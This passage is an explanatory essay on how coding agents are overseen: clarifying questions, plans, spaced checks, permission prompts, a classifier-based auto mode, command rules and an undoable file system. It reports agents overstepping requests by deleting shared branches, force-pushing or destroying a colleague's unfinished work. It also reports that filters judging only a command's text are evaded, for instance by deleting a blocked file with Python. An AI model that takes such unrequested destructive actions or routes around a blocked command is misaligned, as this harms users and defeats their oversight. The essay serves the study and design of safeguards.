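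In a separate test, the same researchers let three models ask questions at any point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through. By then, it would usually have been too late for questions about the goal.

Critics of clarifying questions say that agents will ask too many, and *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) provides some support. Removing information from descriptions of software problems cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, but asking more questions didn't reliably restore it. Performance often levelled off or fell as the answers added irrelevant material. Some questions were also about things a user couldn't be expected to know, such as the internal state of a cache manager. A question that has only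 a chance *q* of settling the matter is worth asking only when *q* × *p* × *L* exceeds *c*.

The same researchers then trained a small model to ask for information that affects the result and that users can provide. Agents that used its questions solved about as many problems as those that used GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) similarly keeps questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, since a wrong guess does no harm if every answer leads to the same program. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about equally often can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed.

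The complaint therefore justifies choosing questions carefully, but it is a weak reason to stop asking them. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a simulated user that had the full problem description and would keep answering, whereas a real person might stop reading after the third question.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code paused on its own, it did so to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users still interrupted it, most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Anthropic cautions that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

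### Plans and spaced checks

An agent can ask about an ambiguous instruction only if it notices the ambiguity. When it misreads an instruction without realizing it, a plan can still reveal the mistake, provided the plan is as specific as "Delete these fourteen branches from the shared server". The programmer can then correct the agent before it acts, which makes a plan the closest substitute for a chatbot's answer.

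People seem to read plans rather than approve them by reflex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must come from disagreements about design or from users changing their minds, so 39% isn't the rate at which Claude misreads instructions.

A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the user may need to check again while the agent works. For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, explained how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

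Horvitz's rule applies to a single decision, but in a task with many steps, one early error spoils every later step. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without errors only about 35% of the time. Someone who checks only at the end will often have to search a long record and redo most of the work, but checking every step takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

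Zhou and colleagues' method starts from the last step and works backwards. For each point in the task, it estimates how long the user would take to confirm the result, find any error and wait for steps to be repeated, then chooses the next check to minimise the expected total time.

In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking the agents' work at intervals, rather than only at the end, cut the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks made the task 4.5% slower.

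The planted errors were faults in execution, such as the agent fetching a tomato when the recipe needed an onion, so the experiment didn't test how well people notice a misread request. But a misreading usually affects a task from the first steps, where spaced checks saved the most time.

The method counts only the user's time and assumes that the agent can redo any step it got wrong. If step three deletes a colleague's branch, a check at step five finds the mistake but doesn't undo it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be. The decision rule supports this, because a large enough *L* justifies an interruption even when *p* is very small.

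### Permission without context

A permission prompt stops the agent immediately before an action, when the user can still veto it. The prompt usually shows the command but not the interpretation that produced it. To judge a command that deletes every branch matching a pattern, the programmer must work out which branches match, where they are and who is using them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which technical users can evaluate but others typically can't. Pressing "no" also doesn't tell the agent what the user meant.

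Users rarely reject the commands an agent proposes. Anthropic gave an approval rate of 93% when it introduced auto mode, and the rate had risen to 97% by August. That rate may be appropriate, since users should approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are good.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of carelessness. The 1,053 paid testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may do better on real projects. But practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

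More prompts can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who reads each of five requests with one who has approved 300 routine actions and clicks past the harmful one. The obvious response is to show fewer prompts with more information in each. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone. A message such as "This deletes six branches on the shared server, two of them created by other people, and you can't undo it" would give the programmer a good chance of noticing that the agent has misread the instruction.

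But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance. Each rule could allow an action, prohibit it or require a prompt, and the rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

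The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked less of the overreach than the other two groups. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group that used the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Yan can't isolate the cause because the three designs differed in several ways, but the result shows that fatigue from too many prompts isn't the only reason people approve things they didn't request.

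### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, partly in response to internal incidents such as the deletion of remote branches. Five months later, it made auto mode the default on several plans. The mode uses a classifier to make most of the decisions that users had been clicking through.

According to Anthropic's account of the design, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, requests to outside services and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions.

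The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and is expected to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

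Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions. An agent faces the same trade-off between *p* × *L* and *c* when it decides whether to ask.

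In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the shared code. The request didn't mention force-pushing, which overwrites the history on the server, but the classifier could treat the request as permission for it. The classifier's main weakness is therefore in judging what a vague instruction allows, and Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. Yan cites another benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems also missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

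The classifier still did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw, including 137 of the 143 they refused. But anyone could have recognised those commands as dangerous, and the testers had no private intentions that the commands could violate. The experiment therefore compares how well people and the classifier reject obviously bad actions, but doesn't test whether either would notice that a reasonable-looking action isn't what the user meant.

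Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion, though people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

Critics can object that a second model lacks the same information as the first. If nobody has written down that a colleague has half-finished work on login-v2, neither model has that information. The classifier may have even less information than the agent because it doesn't see command results. The programmer reading the same command might remember the colleague's work.

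The best answer to this is that the classifier only needs to recognize that the user hasn't said what they meant. It can block a deletion on the server because the request never mentioned the server. Neither model knows whether the programmer wanted the server included, but if the agent then asks instead of guessing, the programmer can tell it.

The classifier can catch a misreading only when the resulting action looks dangerous enough to block. If an agent asked to "tidy" a file removes a section the programmer wanted, the edit never reaches the classifier because it stays inside the project. Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, so the programmer may discover the misreading only in the finished work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

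### Rules that require an explicit request

Some losses are serious enough to justify a fixed rule. According to Anthropic's release notes from June 2026, auto mode blocks several git commands that discard uncommitted work unless the user asked to discard it. It also blocks commands that tear down cloud infrastructure unless the user named the specific stack (a group of resources that a team manages together) to tear down.

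Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the information it lacked. It now receives the repository's current git status before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, which helps it predict what the command would destroy.

A list of commands is never complete. The release notes don't mention the forced removal of a worktree, which destroyed Gaubert's unfinished changes at Mergify, although the classifier's general rule against irreversible loss might cover it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, a filter had failed because it judged a command by its text rather than its effect. If the harness blocks the usual delete command, for instance, an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge the real effect of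 an action, which should close many of these gaps but makes the rules depend on a model that sometimes misjudges that effect.

### Making the wrong guess cheap

Undo doesn't change *p*, the chance of a mistake, but it reduces *L*, the loss if one happens. If the programmer can restore a deleted branch in four minutes, a 20% chance of deleting the wrong one means losing 0.8 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead rather than ask a question that takes a minute. The user then reads the result and corrects it, much as in chat.

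Many agents work without this protection. Zhong and colleagues found that the harm was permanent in 40% of the reports where they could tell whether the user recovered. They built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent restore an earlier state.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. A misread instruction resembles those three cases, because an agent that believes the programmer wanted the server's branches deleted has no reason to restore them.

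In those three tasks, YoloFS still held the changes for the user to reject. The user has to read them and could again approve out of habit. But reviewing one set of changes at the end of a task takes far fewer decisions than approving every command, and it shows the user what actually changed. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as usual, and needed less input from the user.

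YoloFS can hold back changes only to files on the user's own machine. It can't hold back an email, a payment or a deletion on someone else's server. Whether those can be undone depends on the service, and, as Railway's customers found, a service's undo feature may not cover every way an agent can make changes.
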